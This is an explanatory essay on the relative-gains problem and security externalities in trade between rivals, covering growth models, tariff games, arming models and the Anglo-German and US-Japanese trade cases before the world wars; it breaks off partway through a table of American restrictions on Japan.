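# Cumulative gains and security externalities in cooperation between rivals

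## What makes a gain cumulative

Rivals often trade, license technology and sign treaties, and usually both sides benefit. A government may still turn down a profitable deal because it expects its rival to profit more and to put the profit into armies, factories or laboratories. Scholars of international relations call this the relative-gains problem. It is most acute for cumulative gains, meaning gains that help a state win further gains, because a small advantage today might grow into a large one. Officials and scholars have worried about this in trade between the great powers before 1914, the factories of occupied Europe, Japanese semiconductors in the 1980s and, in this decade, the chips that train AI systems.

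### Absolute and relative gains

A state's absolute gain from cooperation is how much better off it is than it would be with no agreement. Its relative gain is its absolute gain minus its rival's. Suppose rivals A and B each start with a capability of 1.00, where capability is the stock of wealth, industry and knowledge that a state can draw on for strength. A deal raises A to 1.06 and B to 1.04. A's absolute gain is 0.06 and B's is 0.04, so A's relative gain is 0.02 and B's is minus 0.02. B is richer than it was but slightly weaker relative to A.

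B may care about this because no government stands above the two of them. If A later breaks its word or attacks, no court or police force will come to help, and B has to rely on its own strength and on any allies it can find. How safe that strength makes B depends on how much A has. Realists, the school that puts most weight on this condition of anarchy, conclude that states watch the gap as well as their own takings. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, examines the best-known statement of the view, which the political scientist Joseph Grieco published in 1988. Grieco argued that a state will refuse or leave an arrangement if it expects its partners to gain more, even when its own absolute gain would be large. He also proposed a formula for how a state values a deal:

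value = own gain − s × (rival's gain − own gain)

Here s is the state's sensitivity to gaps, and Grieco took it to be above zero even between allies.

Grieco's formula permits some deals that his verbal argument rules out. Lieshout tries a case in which a state expects 25 units and its partner 60. Under Grieco's verbal rule, the state refuses. With s at 0.7, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, which is positive, so the state accepts. In the deal between A and B, B would refuse only if s were above 2, meaning that it gave each unit of the gap more than twice the weight of each unit of its own gain. Lieshout also objects that Grieco leaves out what happens without a deal. A state that faces destruction by a common enemy will gladly join an alliance even if its ally gains far more.

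A larger difficulty is that the formula doesn't determine the size of s. A gap of 0.02 that will fade within a few years deserves less weight than one that will grow, so B needs some idea of how the gap will change after the deal.

### Consumption, reinvestment and faster growth

Whether A's extra 0.06 is cumulative depends largely on how A uses it. If A's citizens consume it, as better food or foreign holidays, it is gone by the end of the year. A then drops back to 1.00 unless the deal delivers another 0.06, and B can prevent that by leaving the deal. If A reinvests the gain in steel mills or machine tools, the 0.06 adds to the stock from which A grows, and A keeps it even if the deal collapses. A gain can also change A's growth rate, for instance when A acquires a production method or a research tool that makes every later unit of investment more productive.

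Unlike a gain that is consumed, a gain put to either of the other two uses leaves something to build on. It comes close to what the political scientist Stephen Van Evera calls a cumulative resource, one whose possession makes it easier to keep or acquire other resources. In practice the uses overlap. Imported grain is consumed, but it also frees farmhands for the army or the arms works, so it can create a security externality, an effect of an exchange on a state's security that the traders do not take into account.

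A simple growth rule makes the differences visible. The numbers that follow are an illustration and describe no actual pair of countries. Let each state's capability x grow as

dx/dt = k·x^p

The left side is the speed of growth. The constant k sets the general pace, and the exponent p sets how strongly growth depends on the size already reached. The percentage growth rate is k·x^(p−1). With p below 1 this rate falls as a state gets bigger, with p equal to 1 it stays constant, and with p above 1 it rises, which is the case of increasing returns. Start A at 1.06 and B at 1.04, give both the same rule, and wait nine years:

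| Growth rule | A in year 9 | B in year 9 | Absolute gap | A divided by B | B's delay behind A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5, k = 0.05 | 1.57 | 1.55 | 0.024 | 1.016 | 0.39 years |
| p = 1, k = 0.05 | 1.66 | 1.63 | 0.031 | 1.019 | 0.38 years |
| p = 2, k = 0.1 | 23.04 | 16.25 | 6.79 | 1.418 | 0.18 years |

At the start, A is 1.019 times as strong as B, and the absolute gap is 0.020. With p at 0.5, the ratio shrinks slowly towards 1, reaching 1.009 by year 50, while the absolute gap widens a little.

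Ordinary compounding, with p equal to 1, keeps the ratio at about 1.02, where the deal put it. The absolute gap in money doubles about every fourteen years because both economies are growing. Both measures are correct, but for most questions about military strength the ratio is the better guide, since B's own means grow as fast as the gap does. Reinvestment at an ordinary constant rate therefore preserves a lead without enlarging it, whereas people who say that a gain "compounds" tend to imply that the lead grows.

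Only increasing returns turn the small lead into a large one. When p is 2, A is 1.04 times as strong as B after five years and 1.42 times as strong after nine. Most of the change comes late, when growth has become very fast. AI systems that speed up AI research are the leading modern candidate for this kind of growth.

### What a delay is worth

A's lead over B in ratio is A's capability divided by B's at the same moment. Its lead in time is how long B will take to reach A's present level. People often treat the two as interchangeable, but they can give very different impressions in a fast-growing system.

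If A and B grow by the same rule, A's lead in time never changes. A starts at 1.06 and B at 1.04. Once B reaches 1.06, it repeats A's path, so it always trails A by the time it took to climb from 1.04 to 1.06. This holds for any value of p. With p = 1 and 5 per cent growth, the delay is ln(1.06/1.04)/0.05 = 0.38 years, or between four and five months. With p = 2 and k = 0.1, it is (1/1.04 − 1/1.06)/0.1 = 0.18 years, or 66 days.

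Compounding changes how large a gap a given delay produces. The ratio between the two states equals e raised to the delay times the average growth rate over that delay. At 5 per cent growth, a delay of four or five months produces a gap of 2 per cent. In year 9 of the case with increasing returns, capability is growing at a rate of roughly 190 per cent a year, and a delay of 66 days produces a gap of 42 per cent. The higher k in that case does not explain the larger gap, because if k is 0.1 and p is 1, the delay is almost the same, at 0.19 years, but the ratio stays at 1.02 for ever.

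Growth with p at 2 cannot continue for long. Under the formula, A's capability becomes infinite in the middle of the tenth year and B's about two months later, but any real process will run into some limit of energy, materials or ideas before then. Suppose growth stops at a capability of 100. When A reaches that limit, B is at about 36, so A is 2.8 times as strong. B reaches 100 66 days later. Whether those 66 days matter depends on what A can do in them. They are of little use to a state whose conversion time, the time it needs to turn an economic gain into usable military strength, runs to years.

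The delay lengthens only if A grows by a better rule than B or holds B back. Under ordinary compounding, if A grows at 6 per cent while B stays at 5, the delay increases by a fifth of a year every year and reaches 2.4 years after a decade. If A stays at 5 per cent and cuts B's growth to 4, the delay after a decade is 3.0 years, although the ratio is about 1.13 in both cases. The delay can also shrink, because followers copy, hire away engineers and avoid the leader's mistakes. If B grows at 6 per cent and A at 5, B draws level in under two years. One percentage point of growth, sustained for a decade, has a larger effect than the entire original deal. A government in B's position therefore has less to fear from an uneven split than from a deal that permanently improves A's way of growing, and A should worry most about handing over the method that gave it the lead.

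### When a rival would use its lead

A's lead harms B only if A might use it against B. *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991) shows this with a simple game-theoretic model. Every state in the model wants only to maximize its own absolute gain, whereas earlier writers had traced the dispute between realists and neoliberal institutionalists, who expect more cooperation, to different assumptions about what states want. The states first choose their economic policies and then decide whether to fight, and a state that gained more in the economic round is more likely to win a war. If states would lose little enough by fighting for war to be a real option, each has to guard against the other's relative gain, and cooperation breaks down. The same states ignore the gap and cooperate if they would lose too much by fighting.

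That threshold depends on the growth rule, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the winner of a war takes everything intact and the odds of winning equal the square of the ratio in strength. Just after the deal, A has a 51 per cent chance of winning and can expect to gain from attacking only if the war costs it less than about 1 per cent of what it owns. Under ordinary compounding, that figure stays the same. Under increasing returns, A's chance of winning in year 9 is 67 per cent, and the break-even cost has risen to 14 per cent. With nuclear weapons on either side, the cost would be far above both figures. The result also depends on squaring the ratio. If the odds merely equalled the ratio, A could expect to win exactly what it already had, and any cost at all would deter it.

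On this account, theorists should explain the weight a state gives to relative gains rather than assume it. Miller (2025) goes further in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, arguing that all gains are relative because states bargain over divisible things, and a larger share for one means a smaller share for the other. That is true of how A and B split the 0.10 their deal creates, but not of the 0.10 itself, which neither would have without the deal.

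Miller's argument is stronger on the prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of cooperation without a government. In this game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In Miller's version, each player loses 15 over three rounds of mutual defection but only 3 over three rounds of cooperation, which is the usual argument for the long-run benefits of cooperating. But this argument assumes that both players remain in the game for the later rounds. If one can use its winnings to eliminate the other, they are no longer playing a prisoner's dilemma.

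Some of the concern about relative gains may be a simple preference, unrelated to fear of war. *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War*, a survey experiment conducted during the trade war between China and the United States, found that when both countries gain from trade, people want their own to gain more. The effect was offset when the other country was losing. Someone who cared only about the gap between the two countries would have liked that outcome best, so the respondents were hardly calculating the balance of power. Their attitudes could still limit which agreements an elected government can sign.

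The number of rivals also matters. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that concern for relative gains obstructs cooperation between two states, but much less if their situation was not already a prisoner's dilemma, and less still when there are more than two competitors. Suppose a third state, C, also starts at 1.00, and A will make C the same offer if B declines. If B accepts, it ends up 0.02 behind A and 0.04 ahead of C. If it refuses, it ends up 0.06 behind A and 0.04 behind C. A government worried about its relative position should therefore take the deal. Snidal allows that relative gains may still affect who cooperates with whom where a small number of states are the most central actors.

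## Trade among the great powers, 1905 to 1985

If worries about relative gains mainly affect who cooperates with whom, as Snidal allowed, states should trade more with their allies than with countries they may have to fight. The political scientist Joanne Gowa explained in 1989 why governments would want this, and in 1993 she and Edward Mansfield tested the idea on eighty years of trade among the great powers.

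### The cost that traders ignore

Gowa begins with the ordinary case for trade. A country that can buy steel more cheaply than it can make it moves workers and capital out of steel and into what it makes relatively well, so the same workforce produces more in total. Households consume some of the extra output. The government can tax away the rest, or draft workers the economy no longer needs, so trade increases the military force the country can support. This applies to wheat and toys as well as to gunpowder, though perhaps less strongly.

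Merchants weigh prices and profits when they trade. If a merchant sells machine tools to a hostile power, the merchant keeps the profit, but the whole country faces the warships that its adversary can now afford. That harm is a security externality, much like pollution from a factory. Because merchants ignore it, they trade more with an adversary than is good for their country, so the government has a reason to impose a tariff or an embargo. Trade with an ally strengthens it, which helps defend both countries. Merchants ignore this benefit too, so they trade too little with allies.

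Gowa expected the contrast to be sharper with two great powers than with several. When there are several, an ally can change sides, taking with it the strength it gained from trade. When there are only two, each ally has one alternative protector, usually an unattractive one, so a great power can be more confident that its trade is strengthening a country that will stay an ally.

After 1945, the United States promoted trade among its allies and restricted trade with the Soviet bloc. According to Haim (2015), in *Alliance Networks and Trade*, it helped set up the European Economic Community because it wanted its allies to grow stronger by trading with one another, and the Soviet Union responded by promoting trade within its own bloc. By 1949, Washington also had export controls meant to slow the growth of Eastern Europe's war potential. Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Zylkin (2022), in *Prudence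 versus Predation and the Gains from Trade*, add that America's allies began to drop their sanctions in 1954, once the fear of a hot war had passed, but American officials still saw trade with the Soviet Union as mostly a gift to Moscow well into the 1970s and 1980s.

### Tariffs between allies and between adversaries

Large countries have a reason to tax imports even when they have no enemies. A country that buys a large share of the world's copper can lower the world price by taxing copper imports, so foreign producers in effect pay some of the tax. If two large countries do this to each other, both lose more from reduced trade than they gain from better prices. Gowa and Mansfield model this as a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which two states choose low or high tariffs each round, and then add the security externality.

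The effect is easiest to see with numbers, which here are illustrative and not theirs. A state gets 3 if it taxes imports while the other keeps its market open, 2 if both markets are open, 1 if both states tax, and 0 if it alone stays open. Let w be the weight that a state gives to the other side's payoff. Between adversaries, a state values each outcome at its own payoff minus w times the rival's. Between allies, it adds w times the partner's payoff instead. With w at 0.4, the payoffs become:

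| Outcome for the state | No security effect | Adversaries | Allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| It taxes, the other stays open | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Both stay open | 2 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| Both tax | 1 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| It stays open, the other taxes | 0 | −1.2 | 1.2 |
| Discount factor needed for free trade | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 |

The discount factor, δ, is what a unit in the next round is worth today. Suppose each state keeps its market open until the other cheats and then taxes for ever. Call the first three payoffs in each column T, R and P. Staying open is worth R in every round, or R/(1 − δ) in total. Cheating brings T once and P in every later round. Openness therefore pays if

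δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

Without a security effect, states will open their markets only if they value the next round at no less than (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 0.50 of the present one. This minimum rises to (3 − 1.2)/(3 − 0.6) = 0.75 between adversaries and falls to (3 − 2.8)/(3 − 1.4) = 0.125 between allies. If governments value the next round at 60 per cent of the present one, two neutral states will open their markets and two adversaries will not. Both adversaries would still prefer open markets, worth 1.2 to each, to a tariff war, worth 0.6. They do not open their markets because the gain from cheating is larger relative to the gain from cooperating than it is for neutral states.

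The effect on allies is even stronger. Once w reaches 0.5, allies no longer face a dilemma, since each does at least as well with an open market whatever the other chooses. Doubts about loyalty undo much of this effect. If an ally is 95 per cent likely to stay loyal and will otherwise join the enemy, the expected weight falls from 0.4 to 0.36 and free trade needs a discount factor of 0.17. At 70 per cent, the required discount factor rises to 0.37, and at even odds the ally carries no more weight than a neutral. This is why Gowa expects more free trade within alliances when only two great powers exist.

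The same weight, w, determines whether a state will accept an uneven deal. A state that gains 1 while its rival gains 2 values the deal at 1 − 2w and refuses it if w exceeds 0.5. Grieco's formula ranks deals in the same order when w equals s/(1 + s), so a w of 0.5 corresponds to a sensitivity s of 1.

### How reinvestment raises the weight

A weight of 0.4 or 0.5 looks high for a single year's harm. Suppose that each unit a rival gains costs a state only 0.05 a year in lost security. If the rival's citizens consume the gain, the harm ends with the year and w is 0.05. If the rival puts the gain into a shipyard that lasts indefinitely, the cost recurs every year. With a discount factor of 0.9, it adds up to

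0.05 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ...) = 0.05/(1 − 0.9) = 0.5

If the rival also reinvests the shipyard's profits, so that the harm grows by 5 per cent a year, the sum is 0.05/(1 − 0.9 × 1.05), or about 0.91.

In the tariff game, that growth is enough to end free trade between adversaries. Their discount factor in this example is 0.9, which exceeds the 0.80 they need when w is 0.5 but falls short of the 0.97 they need when w is 0.91. They can no longer sustain free trade once the harm grows by roughly 3.5 per cent a year, a rate that many economies have sustained for decades. Above 11 per cent, the discounted sum of the harm has no limit.

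So far the calculation treats only the rival's gain as cumulative. The state's own gain also compounds if the state invests it. At a discount factor of 0.9, a gain that yields 0.1 a year is worth 1, or about 1.82 if the yield grows by 5 per cent a year. A harm of 0.91 is half of 1.82, so the weight is again 0.5. Compounding therefore makes trade with a rival less attractive only if the rival invests a larger share of its gain or earns a better return on it. Governments that fear a rival's growth may well overlook this, because they notice new foreign shipyards and tend to take their own for granted.

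### Seven powers in nine different years

Gowa and Mansfield tested the argument on trade among Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Russia (later the Soviet Union) and the United States. They studied nine years between 1905 and 1985, five before the Second World War, when there were several great powers, and four during the Cold War. For each year they estimated a gravity model, the standard statistical model of trade, which predicts the trade between two countries from the size of their economies and populations and the distance between them. They added measures of war and alliance to see whether allies traded more than the other factors would predict.

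They concluded that alliances had a large and statistically significant effect on trade, and a stronger one in the bipolar years.

The Cold War effect is hard to attribute entirely to security externalities. Seven countries form only 21 pairs, and in the Cold War six of those pairs included the Soviet Union, whose planned economy would probably have traded little with the West even on friendly terms. Of the other six powers, five belonged to NATO and Japan had a treaty with the United States. The estimate for these years therefore depends on a small number of relationships that had much in common besides an alliance.

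The years also include only one bipolar era, so they are not independent tests of bipolarity. The decades after 1945 also brought new trade institutions, American economic dominance and the recovery of wrecked economies, and no regression on these nine years can separate the effect of the number of great powers from the effects of these other changes. Alliances shaped trade less before 1939 than during the Cold War, which is perhaps the more informative result, because those earlier decades produced two world wars and governments had good reason to fear a rival's gains. Gowa's theory allows for this, because allies could change sides, but the result is equally consistent with governments having given security externalities less thought. *Trading with the Enemy* (Liberman 1996) cites the fluidity of alliances as one reason why relative gains should not hinder cooperation after the Cold War.

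### Later tests of alliances and trade

Allies tend to share traits that could themselves increase trade. Morrow, Siverson and Tabares (1998), in *The Political Determinants of International Trade*, therefore used a gravity model of the major powers from 1907 to 1990 to compare the effects of democracy, similar interests and alliances. Pairs of democracies traded more, as did pairs with similar interests, but alliances did not consistently raise trade once the model accounted for the number of great powers. Gowa and Mansfield replied in 2004 that coding errors had affected these results. They also found that alliances matter more for trade in goods with economies of scale, whose unit cost falls as output rises. This is likely because manufacturers must build large plants to sell such goods cheaply, and hesitate to build them for markets that a diplomatic quarrel could close.

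Haim's study extended the analysis from pairs of countries to whole networks. The American embargo on Cuba shows why this might matter. Cuba alone could never have threatened the United States, however rich it became, but because of its ties to Moscow, a stronger Cuba also strengthened the Soviet bloc. Haim used alliance data for 1948 to 2006 and, for each pair of countries, subtracted the number of allies that only one of them had from the number they shared.

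In a model close to Gowa and Mansfield's original, a direct alliance was associated with as much additional trade as about 25 shared alliances. The figure fell to about 14 when Haim controlled for common borders, languages, currencies and trade agreements. It fell to four when Haim also controlled for shared democracy and similar voting at the United Nations, and the effect of a direct alliance was then no longer statistically significant. Belonging to the same cluster of allies predicted nearly four times as large an increase in trade as a direct alliance did. The effects in any one year are modest, at a few per cent when the previous year's trade is held constant.

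Haim's clusters fit the Cold War better than its aftermath. In 1960 the shortest chain of alliances from Moscow to Washington ran through China, Yemen, Libya and France. By 2000 the same method put the United States and Russia in a single cluster, presumably partly because Haim counts non-aggression pacts and loose ententes as well as promises of defence. A link between alliances and trade also does not prove that governments were weighing their rivals' gains. Haim notes that firms, to protect their investments, also avoid countries that might fall out with their own, and this would produce much the same pattern.

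Comparing different goods traded by the same countries avoids some of these problems. Alekseev and Lin (2025), in *Trade Policy in the Shadow of Conflict*, studied dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military applications, such as machine tools and chemicals. Hostility between two governments, or a planned economy in one of them, should reduce all their trade, whereas a security externality should affect dual-use goods most. In 1990 dual-use trade within each Cold War bloc was as high, relative to other trade, as a 40 per cent subsidy would have made it. This advantage had disappeared by 2019, but the war in Ukraine has since reversed about half of the decline among today's blocs.

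This is better evidence for Gowa's mechanism than the 1993 test. But the timing fits poorly, because the effect peaked in 1990, after the Berlin Wall had fallen, when fear of a Soviet attack was far lower than in the 1950s or the early 1980s. Export rules and supply chains take years to change, which may explain the delay.

### Arming in reply

A w of 0.4 treats the rival's additional strength as a loss that the state cannot offset. Morrow (1997), in *When Do "Relative Gains" Impede Trade?*, objects that the state can arm in response and pay for the arms out of its own gain from trade. Suppose the state gains 1 and the rival gains 2, and the rival spends a tenth of its gain, 0.2, on weapons. The state can spend the same amount, which keeps the military difference between them as it was before the deal, and still have 0.8 left. It would lose by trading only if the rival put more than half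 of its gain into arms.

Actual military budgets are much smaller than that. Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Yotov (2019), in *Arming in the Global Economy*, quote estimates for 2017 of 3.1 per cent of GDP for the United States and 4.3 per cent for Russia. A rival that spent 4.3 per cent of any additional income on arms would have to gain 23 times as much as its partner before the partner could no longer match it. Even at 15 per cent, it would have to gain almost seven times as much. On Morrow's reasoning, w is roughly the share of its gain that the rival spends on arms, so a weight of 0.4 would describe a country already close to a war economy.

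The objection depends on the state being able to respond in time and in kind. If the rival can convert its gains into arms faster than the state can, it may attack before the new defences are ready. The state also can't always buy an equivalent of what the rival gained, particularly if that was a technique rather than income. And a rival may invest its whole gain for ten years and arm afterwards, and the state can then match it only if it has been investing too. In ordinary trade between industrial economies of similar wealth, the conditions for these exceptions are fairly hard to meet, and Morrow's argument seems to answer most of the relative-gains case against such trade.

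### Trade when countries choose how much to arm

Economists have since built models in which each country chooses both its arms and its trade policy. The results depend on what the arms are for and how trade changes the return from using them.

In the model by Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Yotov, two countries arm to claim shares of a disputed resource such as oil. Each also imports a good that the other makes more efficiently. If one country seizes more of the oil, the other produces less for export, so the aggressor pays more for its imports. Trade with a rival gives each side a stake in the other's output, and total arming falls. Trade with a friendly third country has the opposite effect if the two rivals compete to sell it the same good. Each rival can then raise the price of its own exports by taking oil from the other, so both arm more.

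Using data from the years around the end of the Cold War, Garfinkel and colleagues found that countries that traded more with their rivals spent less on their militaries, while those that traded more with friends spent more. They describe the evidence as suggestive. The easing of tension around 1990 cut defence budgets and opened East–West trade at the same time, so trade and military spending could have moved together without either causing the other, although the results held up in several specifications designed to deal with this kind of problem. In an earlier model by Garfinkel, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2013), however, free trade at some world prices leads rivals to arm so heavily that the cost exceeds the gains from trade, and one or all of them would be better off without trade.

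The 2022 model by Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Zylkin comes closest to addressing the worry about cumulative gains, because it includes saving. In the first period, two countries are at peace and divide their income between consumption, saving and arms. In the second period, conflict breaks out with a known probability. If it does, both countries' savings are pooled and divided according to their relative armaments. The smaller country spends a larger share of its income on arms and saves a smaller share, because it has little to lose and could gain part of its rival's wealth.

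Trade between countries of unequal size helps the smaller one more. If one country has nine times the resources of the other and their goods are moderately good substitutes (an elasticity of 4), trade in the model raises the larger country's income by 6 per cent and the smaller country's by 84 per cent. The ratio of their incomes falls from 9 to 5.2. With a 90 per cent chance of conflict, the larger country's share of the contested pool drops from about 73 to 67 per cent. This loss almost exactly cancels its benefit from trading, and it would do better to refuse trade with an even smaller rival. Two countries with equal resources and the same elasticity would each gain 26 per cent in income and keep half of the pool.

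In the examples that Garfinkel and colleagues work out, the larger country turns down trade only when it holds roughly 85 per cent or more of the two countries' resources. This reverses the usual picture of a declining power that fears a large competitor. The gap in resources between the United States and the Soviet Union was never that wide, so if the model explains American trade controls, it must be because the Americans had little to gain from Soviet goods. Refusal is rarer when the countries can also trade in later periods, and it can disappear altogether when the goods are hard enough to replace, because a small rival that grows also becomes a better customer.

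The analysis so far takes the probability of conflict as given. In *Trade Interdependence, Arming and the Choice between War and Peace*, Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2025) let the two countries decide whether to fight. War destroys part of the disputed resource and ends trade, but the winner saves on arms in later years. A peaceful settlement preserves trade but covers only the current period, so both sides may have to arm again before the next negotiation. The more the countries care about the future, the more attractive a decisive war becomes. A high discount factor sustains cooperation in the tariff game because both players expect to be there for the later rounds, but here it can undermine cooperation, for the reason Miller gave about players who can eliminate one another.

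In the model, peace is stable if war would be destructive enough, however the countries divide the resource and however little they gain from trade. When war would be only moderately destructive, trade can keep the peace if the two countries' goods are different enough. If the goods are too similar, peace holds only between countries of unequal size, because equally sized countries arm most heavily and so would save most by ending the rivalry through war. Nuclear weapons presumably put the Cold War powers past the point where peace is stable regardless of trade, which would make the commercial gains that worried American officials much less dangerous than they seemed.

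Governments can also use Gowa's externality to help decide which goods to restrict. Alekseev and Lin calculate the best export tax for each dual-use good, much as an economist would set a tax on pollution. In their illustration, roughly 20 cents of each dollar of American chip exports to China end up with the Chinese military, and 10 cents return to the United States inside electronics that Americans buy. The best tax is higher when the military's share is large, and lower when the share that returns is large or when China can easily make its own substitutes. These differences are lost when a single w is used for all trade between two countries.

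Alekseev and Lin infer from American military budgets that the United States values the probability of winning a conflict with China at 2.5 times its annual GDP, although the figure is sensitive to their assumptions about existing weapons stocks. Trade policy is a fairly weak instrument in their model. Domestic industrial policy has about five times the effect because most defence goods are produced at home, and shipment through third countries halves the effect of trade restrictions. American export controls become far more powerful when the rest of the Western coalition adopts them too.

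## Trade with enemies before and during the world wars

Twice in the first half of the twentieth century, the world's leading economic power traded heavily with a rival it was also arming against. Britain bought German steel, dyes and machinery until they went to war in August 1914. The United States sold Japan oil, scrap metal and cotton through the 1930s. It restricted one product after another between 1939 and 1941, and Japan attacked in December 1941. Political scientists disagree about how far fear of the rival's gains explains what Britain and the United States did.

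### Gaps in gains among several powers

Liberman uses both cases to argue that such fears have little influence on trade when there are several great powers. One reason is that alliances shift, which Gowa's theory also allows for. Britain and France nearly went to war over the Sudan in 1898 but settled their colonial disputes in 1904. A government that gives up profitable trade to weaken a rival may be weakening a future partner, or may lack the money to face a different enemy a few years later. Liberman also expects the gaps in gains to be small between the countries that threaten each other most. This is plausible, because countries able to threaten each other are often of similar size, and equals tend to share the benefits of trade fairly evenly. Finally, restricting trade is a hostile act and may provoke more danger than it removes.

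Liberman also argues that earlier studies exaggerated the role of security because they did not separate it from protectionism. A government might put a tariff on German steel to slow the growth of the German navy or to protect its own steelmakers, and the trade figures would look the same.

Liberman summarizes the argument in terms of relative gains in general, and none of it deals specifically with gains that compound. John Matthews took up these cumulative gains in a separate article in the same 1996 issue of *International Security*.

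The point about alliances still applies when gains compound. In the shipyard example, a harm that grew by 5 per cent a year gave the rival's gain a weight of 0.91. If the rival has a 30 per cent chance of becoming an ally, and an ally's strength helps as much as an enemy's hurts, the expected weight is 0.91 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.36. That is lower than the 0.5 for a harm that never grows but comes from a rival certain to be an enemy. Doubt about who the enemy will be can therefore lower the weight by more than compounding raises it, but for a government that is sure of its enemy, the weight stays at 0.91.

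### Who can find another partner

In *Compound Containment*, Kim (2022) uses the same two rivalries to examine when a leading power will add economic restrictions to its military containment of a challenger. "Compound" refers to this combination, not to compounding growth. Kim assumes that the challenger has the smaller and less developed economy, that it benefits more from the trade, and that this worries the leading power. But both sides lose from breaking off trade, so the leading power will do it only if the challenger would lose more. Which side would lose more depends mainly on alternative partners, meaning other countries that could replace most of what each side now gets from the other.

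As a hypothetical example, suppose the trade is worth 4 to the leading power and 6 to the challenger. Suppose also that if the trade stops, a side with good alternative partners can replace 80 per cent of its benefit, and a side without them can replace 20 per cent.

| Who has other partners | Leading power loses | Challenger loses | Leading power's relative change | Kim's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
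| Only the leading power | 0.8 | 4.8 | +4.0 | Restrict trade |
| Only the challenger | 3.2 | 1.2 | −2.0 | Keep trading |
| Both | 0.8 | 1.2 | +0.4 | Little reason to restrict |
| Neither | 3.2 | 4.8 | +1.6 | Restrict trade |

Kim considers it unrealistic that neither side would have other partners in a modern world with many economic centres.

Kim's assumption that the challenger benefits more from the trade is hard to defend when only the challenger has other partners. The challenger could get most of its 6 elsewhere, so it gains only 1.2 compared with having no agreement, while the leading power gains 3.2. Because the leading power gains more, it has no reason to fear relative gains, and Kim's explanation for the leading power's restraint is then close to Liberman's.

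The calculation also leaves out what the challenger has already learned. Kim counts know-how, technology and organizational skills among the benefits of trading with a more advanced economy, and the challenger keeps these after an embargo. Restrictions therefore do the most harm when they cover things a country uses up, such as fuel, though they can also stop it from acquiring new techniques.

### Britain and Germany, 1898 to 1914

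In May 1903 Joseph Chamberlain, a leading member of Britain's Unionist government, launched a campaign for tariffs on foreign goods and preference for trade within the empire. He argued that a nation should judge its greatness by its position relative to others, not by comparison with its own past. The campaign's supporters believed that Britain's open market had helped German industry grow at the expense of British firms. This belief had some basis, since German steelmakers used their advantage to expand and install the latest equipment.

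But British industry had come to depend on the imports Chamberlain wanted to tax. According to Kim, Germany supplied nearly a quarter of Britain's imported manufactures. By 1912–13 it provided about 43 per cent of the steel castings and 10 per cent of the steel plates that Britain used, and shipbuilders were among the best customers. Cheap steel helped British yards build up to 60.6 per cent of the world's new ships between 1909 and 1913. Cheap ships in turn helped British shipping lines, which owned a third of the world's tonnage by 1914 and earned about £100 million a year. These lines bought nearly all their insurance in Britain. Of all the gains from this trade, these gains to Britain were the most likely to have been cumulative.

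Other countries could not easily have replaced these supplies. France and Russia lagged far behind Germany in steel, machinery and chemicals, and American mills were struggling to meet demand at home. British textile makers relied on Germany for 90 per cent of their synthetic dyes in 1913.

Germany was much less vulnerable to a break in trade. Britain sold it mostly coal, fish, textiles, yarn and some machinery. An adviser told the prime minister, Arthur Balfour, that Britain had a practical monopoly only in goods such as steam coal and jute. The British Empire's overseas possessions supplied about 12 per cent of Germany's food and raw materials, but the United States, Russia and Argentina could have replaced much of this. Officials also expected the Dutch and Belgian ports to keep German trade moving even under a naval blockade. German firms sold more to Belgium and the Netherlands than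 to Britain, and nearly four times as much to Russia as British firms did.

Chamberlain's proposal split the cabinet in 1903. The Unionists lost the 1906 general election heavily and made tariffs official party policy in 1907. The Liberals kept free trade through a naval arms race and two crises over Morocco. The Liberal leader Herbert Asquith warned that retaliation would hurt Britain more than its rivals. Neither party imposed retaliatory tariffs on Germany before the war.

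Both Liberman and Kim can account for this. Kim describes the debate better, because both free traders and tariff reformers argued about Britain's position relative to Germany. But Liberman's complaint about confused motives also applies to Kim's evidence. If a tariff would have raised British costs while Germany found other customers, a government that cared only about prosperity would also have rejected it.

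Domestic politics could also explain the decision, since 98 per cent of Liberal candidates defended free trade in their 1906 election addresses. Kim replies that business lobbies were strangely quiet and that the Liberals won even in districts facing fierce foreign competition. Kim also doubts that ministers expected trade to keep the peace, because they were preparing for economic warfare at the same time. These are reasonable objections to explanations based on lobbying or liberal ideology, but they do not show that ministers would have sacrificed any prosperity for relative power, because their choice never required it.

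### The United States and Japan, 1939 to 1941

In the Pacific, the leading power, the United States, had better alternatives to the trade than its rival, Japan. By the late 1930s the United States supplied about 80 per cent of Japan's fuel and over 60 per cent of its imported machinery and machine tools. Raw silk made up 62 per cent of Japan's exports to the United States. It had some military uses, including parachutes, but nylon and rayon were beginning to replace it, and the Navy Department concluded in a report that American industry could manage without it. European countries at war or preparing for it also wanted the oil, metals and machinery that Japan was buying.

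The war in Europe also left Japan with few other suppliers. In October 1940 Japanese negotiators in Batavia, the capital of the Dutch East Indies, asked for 3.15 million tons of crude oil and oil products. The oil companies offered 1.1 million. They offered only 33,000 of the 400,000 tons of high-octane aviation gasoline that Japan wanted.

American officials feared that Japan would dominate East Asia, control the raw materials and sea lanes of Southeast Asia, and threaten the Philippines. They wanted to deter Japan while the war in Europe lasted and to weaken its economy in the meantime. The restrictions came in stages:

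| Date | American action |
|---|---|
| June 1938 | "Moral embargo", an informal request to firms to stop selling aircraft and related arms |
| July 1939 | Notice that the 1911 commercial treaty with Japan would end in January 1940 |
| December 1939 | Extension of the moral embargo to aluminium, molybdenum and the technology for making high-quality aviation gasoline |
| July 1940 | Export licensing, with limits on aviation fuel, lubricating oil and the best scrap metal |
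| October 1940 | Ban on exports of all iron and steel scrap to Japan |
| December 1940 to January 1941 | Controls on iron and steel products, copper, brass, zinc and nickel |
| July 1941 | Freeze on Japanese assets, leading to an almost complete embargo by mid-September |

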